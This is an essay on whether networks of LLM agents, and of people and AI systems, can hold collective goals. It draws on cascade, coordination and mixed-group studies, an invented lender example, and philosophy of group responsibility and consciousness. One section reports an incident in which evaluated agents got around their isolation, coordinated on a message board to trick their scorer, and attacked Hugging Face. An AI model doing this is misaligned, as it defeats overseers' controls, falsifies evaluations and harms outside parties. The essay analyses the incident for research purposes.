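Agents who all meet at random are easy to treat as one group. In *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, Baumann and Starnini (2026) placed 1,000 agents in networks where some had many more contacts than others. Each agent learned how many of its contacts had shared a political post and decided whether to share it too, then decided again if more contacts shared it later. They tested four posts on three networks, running 100 cascades from each of 12 starting shares.

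An agent's decision to share a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as on the fraction of them who had shared it. An agent shared the post at most 1 percent of the time when 2 of its 10 contacts had done so, but between 20 and 94 percent of the time, depending on the post, when 20 of its 100 contacts had. Forecasts that ignored this difference were wrong, and they were worse on networks where the number of contacts varied more. When Baumann and Starnini used the sharing rates they had measured for each number of contacts, they correctly predicted how far posts would spread and roughly how many initial sharers would set off a large cascade.

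On a sparse network, for example, the reach of a post about gun rights jumped from few agents to about 73 percent of them when the share who posted it at the start reached 1.6 percent. Finding this group-level regularity required no knowledge of any particular agent's choices. But forecasting the cascade would take more information than the overall share of agents who had posted. There is no sign of a group goal here either. The agents were instructed to maximise engagement, and the cascade follows from how each of them reacts to its contacts.

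### Ten agents and a hidden number

In all these experiments, agents do well by doing the same thing as others. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses a task in which agents have to act differently from one another. Ten agents each propose a whole number, and the total must equal a hidden target. They can't see one another's guesses and don't know how many others there are. After each round, they learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten made the same guess each round, the total would always be a multiple of ten, so they could never reach a target of 253.

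Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the control condition, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a *persona*, with details such as a name, an occupation and personality traits. In the third, each agent received the rules, a persona and an instruction to think about what the other agents might do.

One of Riedl's tests asks whether the group's total tells us more about its own future than its members do separately:

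S = I(V; V′) − Σ I(Xₖ; V′)

Here V is how far the total is from the target, V′ is the same quantity in the next round, Xₖ is agent k's current guess, and I is information in bits. A positive score suggests synergy. Maisto and colleagues looked for synergy in pairs of simulated birds.

This differs from asking whether a macro state predicts its future as well as the full micro state does. In our three-member group that follows the majority, the current majority gives 0.82 bits of information about the next one, and each member's view alone gives 0.49 bits. So S is 0.82 − 3 × 0.49, or about −0.65, although the majority passes the prediction test exactly. S is negative because the three views largely overlap and the formula counts the shared information three times. Riedl acknowledges that overlap can make the score negative even when synergy exists, and also uses other measures.

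Guesses can also move together because every agent gets the same feedback. To rule out such explanations, Riedl compared the real groups with shuffled versions of the data. In one kind of shuffle, he mixed up which agent had made which guess. In another, he shifted the agents' records in time against each other, which preserved each agent's own pattern but broke any coordination between them. He also removed trends over time.

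Pooling the groups gives statistically strong evidence for synergy, but the effect is hard to see in any single group. In the main version of the test, only about 3.5 percent of groups were individually significant at the 5 percent level. A well-calibrated test would pass about 5 percent by chance even if there were no synergy. The case therefore rests on the pooled results and on corrected scores that were typically above zero in all three conditions.

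The conditions differed more clearly in whether three agents' guesses together helped predict the group's next error. After corrections, the guesses gave detectable information about it only in the third condition, where agents had to think about the others. Even there, three agents' guesses typically predicted the error no better than those of the best two. A nonlocal variable should predict better than a few well-chosen members can, so this is some evidence against one, though Riedl didn't compare pairs with all ten agents.

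Thinking about the others also didn't significantly change how often groups found the number. Neither synergy nor *redundancy* (information the agents share) alone predicted a group's success, but groups with more of both did better. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) takes this as evidence that coordination requires a balance between alignment and different roles. Riedl warns that both properties develop alongside success, so it is hard to tell what causes what.

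The experiment provides some evidence of a group-level regularity, mainly in the third condition. It can't show that a group acquired a goal of its own, because the experimenter gave every agent the goal of reaching the target.

### Adding people

The first bots that researchers put into human groups were much simpler than language models. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) had 1,024 people in 64 networks play a public-goods game, in which the group does better if people cooperate but each person is tempted not to. Cooperation in such games usually declines over time. In some networks, bots using only local information intervened in people's choice of partners, and cooperation rose from 60.4 percent to 79.4 percent.

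No bot needed to know how much the whole network was cooperating, so the experiment shows that local changes to people's ties can produce a predictable change in a group. But the goal of more cooperation came from the researchers, much as a thermostat's designers supply its purpose. To test whether the network itself has a goal, researchers could change the game so that the bots' usual interventions reduce cooperation, then see whether people and bots find another way to raise it.

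Language models can bring habits into a group that nobody chose for it. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) mixed people and AI agents in groups of 24. In each of 40 rounds, participants worked in random pairs. Both members described the same abstract shape in one sentence, then saw each other's sentence and earned more if the two were similar. People knew that some of their partners might be AI agents. The table shows how similar the descriptions in the whole group were by the last round. Identical sentences would score 1 before an adjustment for personal style.

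| Share of agents | People | Agents | Final similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 | 0 | 0.695 |
| 12.5% | 21 | 3 | about 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 16 | 8 | 0.534 |
| 50% | 12 | 12 | about 0.59 |
| 75% | 6 | 18 | 0.725 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that a few agents help people to agree, a moderate number hinders agreement, and a large number restores it on the agents' terms. Judging by the numbers of participants, though, each row describes just one group. Members of a group influence one another for 40 rounds, so 24 similar sentences are not 24 independent pieces of evidence. In groups of this size, luck in the early rounds can also affect the outcome.

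Some evidence supports the dip in the middle. Two more groups in which one-third of the members were agents also ended with weak agreement, after the researchers had told the agents to be either more accommodating or more stubborn. Another group, whose agents ran on a smaller model, reached 0.725. The dip is therefore a plausible group-level regularity for one model, but establishing it would require repeating the experiment with several groups at each share of agents.

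The content of the final descriptions also changed, from words like "rabbit" and "sit" in groups with few agents to words like "triangle" and "asymmetrical" in groups made up mostly of agents. People in the mostly-agent groups agreed less with the final description than people in groups with few agents did. The agents' descriptions were much more alike than people's from the first round, and the agents changed theirs less as the game went on. Someone who had read those first descriptions could probably have guessed where a group with 18 agents would end up. The agents' shared training and majority are enough to explain the result, without supposing that the group itself wanted geometric descriptions against the wishes of its human members.

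*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) found a similar imbalance in pairs, where people often proposed conventions that their AI partner did not adopt. The study is about how two partners adapt to each other, and it does not show a regularity or a goal at the level of a larger group.

*Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) has a stronger design for studying mixed groups. Its experimenters filled 24 rooms of 20 drivers, with eight rooms each containing 5, 10 or 15 AI agents, and had each room choose between roads for 40 rounds. Their main analysis compares whole rooms. (They warn that the rooms with more people tended to fill first, so differences between rooms might partly reflect who arrived early.)

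If people and agents react to the same warning in opposite ways, as the title says, then the number of drivers on each road is not a complete macro state, because a forecaster would also have to know how many of them were people. The opposite reactions would be a useful regularity about mixed traffic, but they would not imply that the traffic had a goal.

### Twelve hundred agents on a message board

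In July 2026, a much larger group formed without anyone planning it. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, which it had meant to keep isolated from one another, but some of them found a way to communicate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what happened next in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

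The investigators report that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board between 8 and 13 July and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had unintentionally given many of the agents impossible tasks, and these agents sought a general way to trick the program that scored them. The investigators infer that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

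The group developed an organisation of its own. Agents agreed on markers for claiming a resource or asking others to stop. One agent became a major coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others recruited volunteers for experiments in which the volunteers would probably lose their chance to complete their own tasks.

The philosopher Alexei Grinbaum argues in *The Hermon Moment* (2026) that the agents formed something less than a corporate agent but more than an aggregate. He calls it the Board, to distinguish it from the software that stored the messages. It was more than an aggregate because its projects and conventions outlasted individual agents, its members had different roles, and agents treated its demands as reasons to act. For example, one agent promised to take part in a risky experiment and then asked for a delay, but decided to keep its promise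 when another agent reminded it.

Grinbaum doesn't think the Board was a corporate agent. Its membership kept changing, it had no single procedure for reaching decisions, and no one could hold it responsible. His title refers to an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels bind themselves by an oath on Mount Hermon. He thinks people will be tempted to imagine a similar founding moment for the Board, although it grew out of thousands of small exchanges.

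His description seems right, but most of it concerns how the agents were organised. He argues that an agent's original task is never enough to explain what it did, because other agents' messages also influenced it. The same is true of two people talking on the telephone. To find a group-level goal, we have to ask what it lets us predict that the agents' shared task and training don't.

We could predict a good deal from those two facts. If many copies of a few models face impossible tasks and want a passing score, we would expect many of them to look for ways to cheat. They would also tend to have similar ideas and find one another's messages persuasive. But we couldn't predict from the task alone what an agent would do on a particular day. On 10 July, most of the board's activity went into ways of deceiving the scorer other than the attack on Hugging Face. Once that attack had taken off,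 more than 90 percent of the 533 agents then active on the board quickly joined it. The board's main project at the time was therefore a macro variable that a forecaster could use without knowing who had proposed the project.

The risky experiments are the best evidence for a goal beyond each agent's own score, because an agent that cared only about passing would not volunteer to fail. A group trying to beat the scorer would want such volunteers. But recruiters looked for agents with little time or budget left, and one told the agent it was recruiting that the agent had no score left to lose. Wijk and colleagues also report that agents were generally inclined to help their peers. If that inclination came from training, it would produce the same sacrifices without a separate group goal.

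The end of the attack is just as ambiguous. Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when the agents had found little that helped them trick the scorer. A group with that goal would have had good reason to give up. But many agents' runs had also ended by then, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, so the attack may have depended on a few members.

The investigators analysed only agents that had used the board. Comparing them with agents that had the same models and tasks but never found it would help to separate these explanations. An experiment that gave agents convincing evidence about the scorer could also help. The agents could already produce correct answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had got them. If the board was pursuing a way past that check, convincing evidence that there was no check should have stopped the attack. If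 newcomers were just copying others, the attack might have continued for some time. Even an immediate stop wouldn't prove that the board had a goal its members lacked, because most of them wanted to get past the scorer themselves.

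## Applying the test to a network of people and AI systems

All the members of the July message board were AI agents. Other networks link AI systems with people, and some philosophers and AI researchers think these networks can have goals of their own, or soon will. They support this view with arguments and imagined cases, not measurements, but we can work out what each claim would have to predict to pass the test.

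### Rescue teams, global brains and moderation bots

*Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophies*, argues that people and AI systems can together form a genuine collective agent, even though the AI isn't conscious. It sets three conditions:

- **Goal alignment:** the parts share a set of goals.
- **Functional complementarity:** people and AI contribute different abilities, such as a doctor's understanding of her patient and a model's speed at finding patterns in scans.
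- **Stable interactivity:** the parts keep adjusting to one another reliably as circumstances change.

The article counts something as part of a system only if the system can't process information without it and can't easily be separated from it. This criterion is meant to avoid counting a scholar who looks things up on Wikipedia as a collective agent with its servers. A radiologist who learns a model's typical errors, while the model learns from her corrections, comes much closer to meeting it than a person with a calculator. According to the article, such close integration is very hard to measure.

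In one of the article's examples, drones and human operators responding to a flood have to choose between evacuating civilians and dealing with a fire that threatens nearby buildings. The AI departs from its preset protocol and puts evacuation first, which the article treats as a sign of real agency. But the departure alone is weak evidence, because a faulty drone could also depart from protocol. To pass the prediction test, the goal of rescuing people would have to let us predict which emergencies will make the team break protocol, whoever is on duty. It would also have to give better predictions than the senior operator's intentions, because the article leaves people in control of the system's goals. If we could predict just as well by asking her, the team would resemble the three members who follow a leader.

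Requiring goal alignment also excludes the most puzzling cases, because if all the parts share a goal, the group's goal is one that its members already have. The kitchen-scale company would not meet this requirement.

According to the article, Carroll and Parola classify the agency of human–AI systems as nonlocal emergence. But their main examples of that category are treaties and mental states, so the claim that a human–AI system belongs in it still needs support. The article also describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right 99.5 percent of the time, and treats this stable accuracy as a property of the system's emergent agency. A stable error rate is a real pattern, but it doesn't establish agency, since thermometers have one too.

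The philosopher Susan Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, makes a claim about a much larger network. Her "Global Brain Argument" runs roughly as follows:

1. AI improves until some systems are "hyperintelligent". They either outdo people at everything or, like today's chatbots, far outdo them at some things while doing worse at others.
2. One or more of these systems is a global brain, an adaptive network of worldwide reach that includes or works with leading apps and search engines.
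3. People connect to it in both directions. For example, they give their data to a social media platform, whose algorithms then influence what they believe.
4. If all this happens, the connected people become part of a global brain.

Schneider thinks hyperintelligent systems and two-way connections already exist. She isn't sure a global brain exists, but expects one within five to ten years unless something unforeseen happens.

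She defines a global brain as either "autonomous", meaning it has developed goals or behaviour of its own, or "leashed", meaning an organisation controls it. Her conclusion would still be true if every global brain were leashed, so someone can accept the whole argument without accepting that any network has its own goals.

Her main example of an integrated network is the set of services that Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs. She points out that Gmail users find it hard to attach a file without storing it in Google's cloud. Saying that this network of people and software wants to keep files inside Google lets us predict that it would find another way to draw files in if a court forced Gmail to work equally well with rival storage. But we could predict the same thing from Alphabet's interest in profit. To show that the network was autonomous, we would need cases where its supposed goal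 and the company's interests led to different predictions, and where the predictions based on the network's goal came true.

Schneider herself raises two problems that make such forecasts difficult. One app can serve several networks, and some parts of a network may be secret, so even experts may be unable to tell where a network begins and ends. Without a list of parts, nobody can write down a coarse-graining map. But a forecaster could propose several boundaries, choose the one that gives the best forecasts, and test it on new events. Overlap between networks wouldn't matter, since only local emergence rules it out.

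The other problem is that a global brain may be too opaque or complex for its owners to predict. It can still pass the prediction test if only its details are opaque, as a chess program's are to people who predict its moves. If nobody can predict a network at any level, it may still be dangerous, but the test gives us no reason to say that it has a goal.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, come closest to the prediction test. They follow Dennett in ascribing a goal to a group only when this helps to predict what it does. They distinguish emergent goals from emergent capabilities, which are things a group can do that no member can. For example, a termite colony easily builds a mound that a single termite may be unable to build. Ascribing the goal of building a mound to the colony could predict its behaviour very well, although it would be unreasonable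 to ascribe that goal to a single termite.

Their AI example is a group of moderation bots on a social network. Each bot's only instructions are to increase engagement or to remove content that users dislike, but together the bots steadily shift users' political views. Hammond and colleagues call such possibilities speculative. In early 2025 they knew of no case of collective agency among advanced AI agents, though simple robots modelled on termites had built large structures without central control.

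Suppose that left-wing posts get the most replies, and that the bots' decisions gradually move users to the left. We could say that the group wants a left-wing public, or just that each bot wants replies. These descriptions lead to different forecasts if right-wing posts start to get more replies after an election. Bots that only want replies will begin to move users to the right. If the bots instead keep moving users to the left, and find new ways to do so when the site changes its rules, the political goal predicts their behavior better. Even then, every bot might have picked up the same political bias in training.

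### A lender that stops at four percent

The following example is invented. A company makes small one-month loans, and three parts of it together determine who borrows:

- A scoring model estimates each applicant's risk of default. It adjusts itself every week to recent repayments.
- Staff can overrule the model, and earn a bonus for each loan they approve.
- Two hundred marketing agents, all copies of one language model, decide whom to invite to apply. Their instructions are to bring in as many completed applications as possible.

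When few borrowers default, the model becomes more lenient and the staff overrule more of its refusals. The agents notice that riskier people are now completing applications, and invite more people like them. Lending grows until about 4 percent of loans are in default. Above that level, the staff spend more time chasing payments and approve fewer doubtful cases. The model becomes stricter, and the agents go back to safer customers. An analyst proposes that the company wants to lend as much as it can while keeping defaults below 4 percent, although nobody set such a limit.

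She first has to find out whether that last part is true. An operator's instructions to an AI system, a bonus scheme, or a contract with the bank that supplies the money may state the group's supposed goal outright. For instance, if the bank charges more whenever defaults exceed 4 percent, the limit comes from a clause that anyone can look up. Such a clause wouldn't settle the matter, since people and AI systems don't always follow their instructions, but the analyst would have to show that her theory predicts better than the clause does. In this example, she finds no such statement of the goal.

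She also has to consider whether each marketing agent has the goal itself. Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems are easy to duplicate, so developers can spread the cost of training one over millions of copies. Perhaps the lender's agents all learned in training that 4 percent is a normal default rate, and each sends fewer invitations when defaults approach it. The goal would then be *duplicated*, and a forecaster could discover it by studying a single copy, as with List's common attitudes. The goal is *distributed* if no part has it and lending levels off near a 4 percent default rate only because of how the parts respond to one another.

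To tell these apart, the analyst can put one agent into a simulated lender with different staff and a different scoring model, and see whether the agent still becomes cautious near 4 percent. She should give the agent a history like the one it would have at the real company, because copies can have biases that appear only after several encounters, as in the naming game.

Copies that have the same goals won't necessarily act as one agent. The two people in the example from Jørgensen and colleagues shared a payoff but could still get stuck on the worse option.

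### Updates, rumours and logs

The kitchen-scale company replaces its staff a few at a time, but a software update can change every copy of a model overnight. Suppose the analyst's coarse-graining map measures the lender's caution by the scoring model's cut-off of 620 points. If an update changes the scoring scale, the map no longer measures caution. She can avoid this by defining caution by what the lender does, such as the share of applicants it accepts. If an update still forces her to rewrite the map, she has a new theory, and the old theory's correct forecasts don't count as evidence for it.

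Updates can cause problems even when the map still applies. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that their models describe agents whose strategies are already consistent with one another. When several agents are learning at once, each can keep reacting to the others' latest changes, and their strategies may cycle. A theory that ascribes one stable goal to the lender might fail during such a period even if it worked well before and after.

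People can also change their behaviour because they hear about the theory. If a manager hears that the company "wants" to keep defaults below 4 percent, he might make this official policy. The analyst's forecasts would then keep coming true only because he was enforcing them. Another manager might be alarmed and order the staff to stay below 3 percent, which would make the forecasts fail. The analyst should therefore leave her forecasts sealed with an auditor until the experiment is over, and keep them off the company's shared drive, where the marketing agents might read them.

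In one respect, the lender is easier to study than the kitchen-scale company. Its computers record every score, invitation and overruled refusal, so the analyst can build a detailed model and compare it directly with her own. But the logs omit some things, such as what the staff say to one another at lunch, and outsiders may not have access to the logs at all. Hammond and colleagues warn that methods for detecting emergent behaviour may need information about deployed agents that outsiders can't get. Even an AI company may lack this information about the agents its own agents deal with.

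### Forty shocks

With the lender's agreement, the analyst now studies one shock a week for 40 weeks. Some shocks simply happen, as when a large local employer closes. Others are changes that the lender makes at her request, such as halving the marketing budget. After each shock, four models predict whether the company will approve more or fewer loans in the following week:

- The group-goal model uses the current default rate, the current amount of lending and a short description of the shock.
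- The trend baseline predicts that lending will keep moving in the same direction as last week.
- The single-component models each use the records of one part of the company. The best of them uses the scoring model's.
- The detailed model uses all the logs to simulate the staff, the scoring model and the agents.

The table shows the order of her steps and what she can infer from each.

| Step | Correct forecasts out of 40 | What she can infer |
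|---|---|---|
| Fix the goal, the map and the list of parts, and seal the forecasts | | Any later success doesn't come from adjusting the theory to fit |
| Compare with the trend baseline | 34 against 22 | Lending responds to shocks in a way that the trend misses |
| Compare with the best single-component model | 34 against 27 | One part's records probably leave out something important |
| Compare with the detailed model | 34 against 35 | Dropping the detail seems to cost little accuracy |
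| Replace the scoring model and repeat with new shocks | 33 or 23 | Whether the pattern depends on that scoring model |
| Tell the staff about the supposed goal and repeat | | Whether the forecasts work only while they are secret |

She has to tell the staff last because she can't make them forget afterwards.

The totals are less informative than they look, because they don't show how often two models disagreed. There are only two possible answers, so whenever two models disagree, exactly one is right. If they were equally good, each disagreement would be like the toss of a coin. The group-goal model beat the trend baseline by 12. It might have won all of 12 disagreements, or 18 out of 24. Even a score of 18 to 6 would happen by luck only about once in 90 tries, so the group-goal model almost certainly is better than the trend. (These odds are rough, because the effects of one week's shock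 can last into the next.)

The comparison with the scoring model's records is closer. If the group-goal model won all of seven disagreements, luck alone would produce that result about once in 128 tries. If it won 13 and lost 6, luck alone would produce a result at least that good about once in 12 tries. Both cases give the same lead of seven, so the analyst needs to publish the results for each shock. She should also test the parts in pairs. If the scoring model's records and the staff's together gave 34 correct forecasts, the marketing agents might have little to do with the limit.

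Beating the trend doesn't show that the company has a goal, either. Another forecaster could use the rule "lending rises when defaults are below 4 percent and falls when they are above it", which mentions no goal and would probably get most of the same forecasts right. To test the goal against this rule, the analyst needs a shock for which they lead to different forecasts.

Suppose defaults stand at 5 percent, and a new scheme lets struggling borrowers take out a second loan to pay off the first. For a while, lending more reduces the recorded default rate. A company that wanted to lend as much as possible within the limit would lend more once it had learned how the scheme worked, but the rule predicts that it would lend less. If none of the 40 shocks was like this, the 34 correct forecasts are evidence of a group-level regularity but not yet of a goal.

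The detailed model did slightly better than the group-goal model, but 40 shocks are too few to show that the two are equally accurate. If their forecasts differed on 11 shocks, the detailed model's long-run accuracy could be anywhere from about 14 percentage points lower than the group-goal model's to about 19 points higher. That many differences would also suggest that each model contained predictive information that the other lacked. The analyst could check whether adding the logs to the group-goal model improved its forecasts.

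If they don't improve, she has good evidence of a real pattern, because she can predict about as well from two numbers and a description of the shock as from the full logs. The simpler model may also be more practical. Jørgensen and colleagues note that a detailed model can take a lot of computation to run, and that some real systems are black boxes where nobody can simulate a new intervention.

### Replacing the scoring model

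The analyst replaces the scoring model first because its records gave better forecasts than those of any other single part. The lender installs a scoring model from another supplier, and the analyst waits for lending to settle. She then repeats the experiment with 40 new shocks, using the same map, supposed goal and 4 percent limit.

If the group-goal model gets 33 right, its accuracy has hardly changed, and she can infer that the pattern didn't depend on anything specific to the old scoring model. This inference would be much weaker if the supplier had trained the new model on the lender's past decisions, since it might have learned the 4 percent limit from them, so a model trained on another company's loans makes a better replacement.

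The limit might still come from the staff or from the marketing agents, so she should replace those in turn. If the forecasts stay accurate after every replacement, the limit probably depends on how the company organizes its parts, for example on who earns a bonus for what and who sees which figures. She could test this by keeping all the parts and changing the bonus scheme. It is less likely that each part holds the goal separately and the others preserve it when one is replaced. In that case, a single part's records should have predicted about as well as the group-goal model did, but the best single part's records gave only 27 correct forecasts.

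A result of 33 would also be a problem for *Cognitive Integration for Hybrid Collective Agency*, which requires each part of a collective agent to be indispensable. The old scoring model was clearly dispensable. The condition makes more sense if it applies to the job of scoring applicants, not to whichever model does it. Otherwise it would exclude the group goals that best survive changes in the group's members.

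Suppose instead that the group-goal model gets only 23 forecasts right, barely more than the trend baseline got in the first experiment. If its accuracy hadn't really changed, a drop from 34 to 23 would happen by luck only about once in a hundred tries. Even so, the goal may not have belonged to the old scoring model alone. That model's records by themselves gave only 27 correct forecasts, so the limit may have depended on how the scoring model and the staff reacted to each other. A distributed goal may disappear when any one of the parts that sustain it changes.

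Other explanations are less interesting. The new model's software might record a default after 30 days without payment, where the old one waited 60, so "4 percent" would no longer mean the same thing. The staff might not trust the new model yet. To find out how much the disruption itself matters, the lender could announce another replacement but secretly reinstall the model it already had. The analyst should also update the detailed model and run it on the new shocks. If the detailed model still gets about 35 right, the lender remains predictable and only the theory about its goal has failed.

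She may find that a limit of 6 percent would have predicted most of the new results correctly. Because she chose this limit after seeing the results, she needs another set of shocks to test it. Her original theory's record of 34 still stands, but the theory now applies only to the lender with its old scoring model.

She can also ask the lender to put the old model back. If her forecasts become accurate again, the replacement probably made them fail. If they don't, something else at the company must have changed.

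## What a real group goal implies for responsibility, consciousness and moral status

Suppose the lender's 4 percent limit survives every replacement, and the analyst concludes that the company has the goal she ascribed to it. If some of its borrowers then lose their homes, people will ask whether the company is to blame. A few may also ask whether a company with its own goals can feel anything, and whether it would be wrong to frustrate those goals. A human adult has goals, responsibilities, feelings and rights together, but a group might have some of these without the others.

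### Who is to blame when a ferry sinks

In 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank, and almost two hundred people died. An inquiry found that the operating company was extremely careless about safety, yet nobody bore a degree of legal responsibility that seemed to match the harm. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, uses the case to illustrate a *responsibility gap*, in which the total blame that individuals deserve seems too small for a serious harm.

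We could close the gap by blaming the company itself. But List warns that we can't infer that companies are responsible just because it would be unfortunate if nobody were. If an unforeseeable mix of foot traffic causes a stampede in a town centre, people may get hurt without anyone having done wrong, and it would be silly to blame the crowd. The ferry company differs from the crowd only if it meets the conditions for responsibility. List gives three, which he applies to people and groups alike:

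- **Moral agency:** it acts on goals, can judge whether its choices are right or wrong, and can let those judgments guide it.
- **Relevant information:** it has the information it needs to make these judgments, or reasonable access to it.
- **Free choice:** it has the freedom and control that its choices require.

Even combined with good results from interventions, passing the prediction test supports using only the first few words on this list. As List points out, many animals pursue goals, but we don't blame them, because they can't judge right and wrong. An ant colony that reliably picks the better nest also pursues a goal without being able to judge right and wrong.

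*Can AI systems have free will?* (List 2024) argues that free will doesn't require unpredictability, so a group can be free even if an analyst can forecast its choices. An agent needs alternatives to choose from, and its own beliefs and desires must make the difference to what it does. Judges rely on the second requirement when they convict someone of a premeditated crime but excuse a sleepwalker. This requirement is hard for groups to meet. When three members follow a leader, the majority's position helps an analyst predict what the group will do but doesn't make the difference to it, so the leader is to blame.

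List argues that no general rule will always pass a group's whole responsibility on to its members, though he accepts that members can deserve some of the blame if they knowingly carried out the group's decisions, authorised them or designed the organisation. Suppose a nine-member board votes seven to two to cut safety checks. Each of the seven can truthfully say that the checks would have been cut without her vote. We can answer them with a subtler rule, under which someone contributes to a result if her act is a necessary part of some set of acts that was enough to produce it. Five votes were enough, and each of the seven votes belongs to some set of exactly five, so all seven members contributed.

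List's harder case has the same structure as that of the three worker-owners, who vote on the premises and so adopt a sacrifice that all of them oppose. If people are responsible only for results they voted for, nobody is responsible for this one. Yet any of the three could have stopped the sacrifice by lying about one premise, so each of them made a difference to the result. But there is nothing to blame them for, because they all voted honestly.

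### A network with nobody to complain to

The lender is an easy case in one respect, because its board could hear a complaint and change its policy. In a different case, one firm runs the scoring model, a second employs the staff and a third supplies the marketing agents. Their linked decisions still keep defaults just below 4 percent, although no firm has chosen that limit. A debt charity finds that lending at this level is ruining some borrowers. It can write to each firm, but each can reply that it handles only its own part. Nobody represents the network, and the network has no procedure for considering the charity's evidence and deciding that 4 percent is too high.

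List's conditions require a capacity, which a network might have even without a spokesperson. It might respond to moral reasons in a dispersed way, for example if staff began refusing harmful loans and the other firms adjusted to support them. The charity could test for this by showing its evidence to everyone involved while their pay and instructions stayed the same. If harmful lending fell and harmless lending didn't, the network might have some ability to respond to moral reasons, though the judgments and the credit might belong entirely to the staff. If lending instead returned to 4 percent by another route, that would be strong evidence that the network has a goal, but it wouldn't be evidence of moral agency.

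In the second case the responsibility gap remains, unless the firms' managers knew or should have known what they were creating. List suggests preventing such gaps by having regulators license powerful groups only if they have procedures that make them fit to bear responsibility. A ferry company without such procedures would not be allowed to run ferries. For our network, regulators would have to inspect the links between the firms, since each firm might meet the requirement on its own.

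List makes a similar proposal for AI. Regulators would permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems were designed to be moral or an agreement transferred liability for what they did. *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* objects that the first option is too technically demanding, and that a transfer agreement plausibly fills a responsibility gap only where we already have independent reasons to hold some group responsible. An agreement would still give ruined borrowers someone to sue, which is worth having even if it doesn't settle who is to blame.

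*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) sorts agency by whether it is legal or moral, individual or collective, and human or non-human. This makes it easier to keep legal and moral responsibility apart. Fourie classes each of the eight combinations as conventional, contested or controversial. The table shows the four collective ones.

| | Human | Non-human |
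|---|---|---|
| Legal | Contested (a people that owes reparations) | Conventional (a corporation that signs contracts) |
| Moral | Contested (a nation that bears guilt for a war) | Contested (a corporation that has moral duties) |

Fourie reserves "controversial" for single non-human agents, such as one AI system that bears legal or moral responsibility by itself. A collective counts as human only if it is a collection of human individuals considered as such, so networks of people and AI systems count as non-human. If a corporation owns the whole network, the network's legal agency is conventional. Our three-firm network isn't a legal person, though, and if it can't judge its own conduct, it isn't a moral agent either. A group can pass the prediction test without being a legal or moral agent, but the typology includes only those two kinds. It then has no place for our network, or for an ant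 colony.

### The case for a conscious United States

Most philosophers who believe in group agents deny that groups have experiences. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, thinks that many of them should be less sure. Schwitzgebel (2014), in *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious*, addresses materialists, who believe that people are conscious because of how their matter is organised. By "conscious" he means that there is something it is like to be the thing in question, as there is presumably something it is like to be a rabbit but nothing it is like to be a bowl of soup. His argument runs roughly as follows:

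1. Rabbits are conscious, so consciousness doesn't require much intelligence.
2. Aliens who talked and behaved like us would be conscious, even if their bodies worked very differently.
3. Some of these aliens could have brains in scattered pieces, or brains made of smaller animals.
4. So a thing can be conscious even if it is spread out in space and has living creatures as parts.
5. The United States has the features that materialists usually cite to explain why brains are conscious.
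6. Therefore, if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious.

Schwitzgebel supports the third step with two invented species. "Supersquids" think with a thousand detachable tentacles that communicate by light. "Antheads" look like woolly mammoths, but their heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. Antheads appreciate Shakespeare, even though none of their insects knows who he was.

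For the fifth step, he starts with quantities. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 10³ connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. The United States has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and a human eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If we count one three-hundredth of what those cells pick up as information from other people, we get

3 × 10⁸ × 10⁸ ÷ 300 = 10¹⁴

Schwitzgebel accepts that the quantity of information isn't enough, since a gigantic download wouldn't be conscious. The information also has to serve coordinated, goal-directed behaviour, and perhaps self-monitoring. He thinks it does in the United States, where the army goes around a mountain instead of crashing into it, the Census Bureau counts the population, and the State Department announces the country's position on foreign affairs.

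Dennett objected, in correspondence with Schwitzgebel, that the United States is so unlike a person that calling it conscious is more misleading than plainly false. David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country's abilities might come mostly from the abilities of individual people and only slightly from how those people are connected. Schwitzgebel replies that a rabbit's ability to spot a snake may likewise come mostly from one part of its brain, which then alerts the rest. Kammerer (2015), in *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, offers materialists a principle for resisting the conclusion. Schwitzgebel, in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, answers that the principle seems ad hoc and may not exclude all existing groups.

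The fourth step seems hard to resist for anyone who accepts the alien examples. The fifth is weaker, because "goal-directed" and "self-monitoring" are loose descriptions that could fit a rabbit and a country for different reasons. Schwitzgebel isn't sure whether he has given a reason to believe the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find better criteria, or a reason to distrust ambitious theories of mind.

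### The case against group experience

List (2015), in *What is it like to be a group agent?*, distinguishes awareness from experience. A group can be aware of something in the sense that it has the information, can report it and can act on it. His university is even asleep, in a way, during the holidays, when its offices close and its email servers send automatic replies, but it would wake up if the press uncovered a scandal. Whether a group also experiences anything depends on which physical or functional features go with experience, and theories disagree about that. According to global workspace theory, consciousness occurs where a system gathers information from many specialised parts and broadcasts it back to them. A group could do that, and the agents' message board of July 2026 arguably did.

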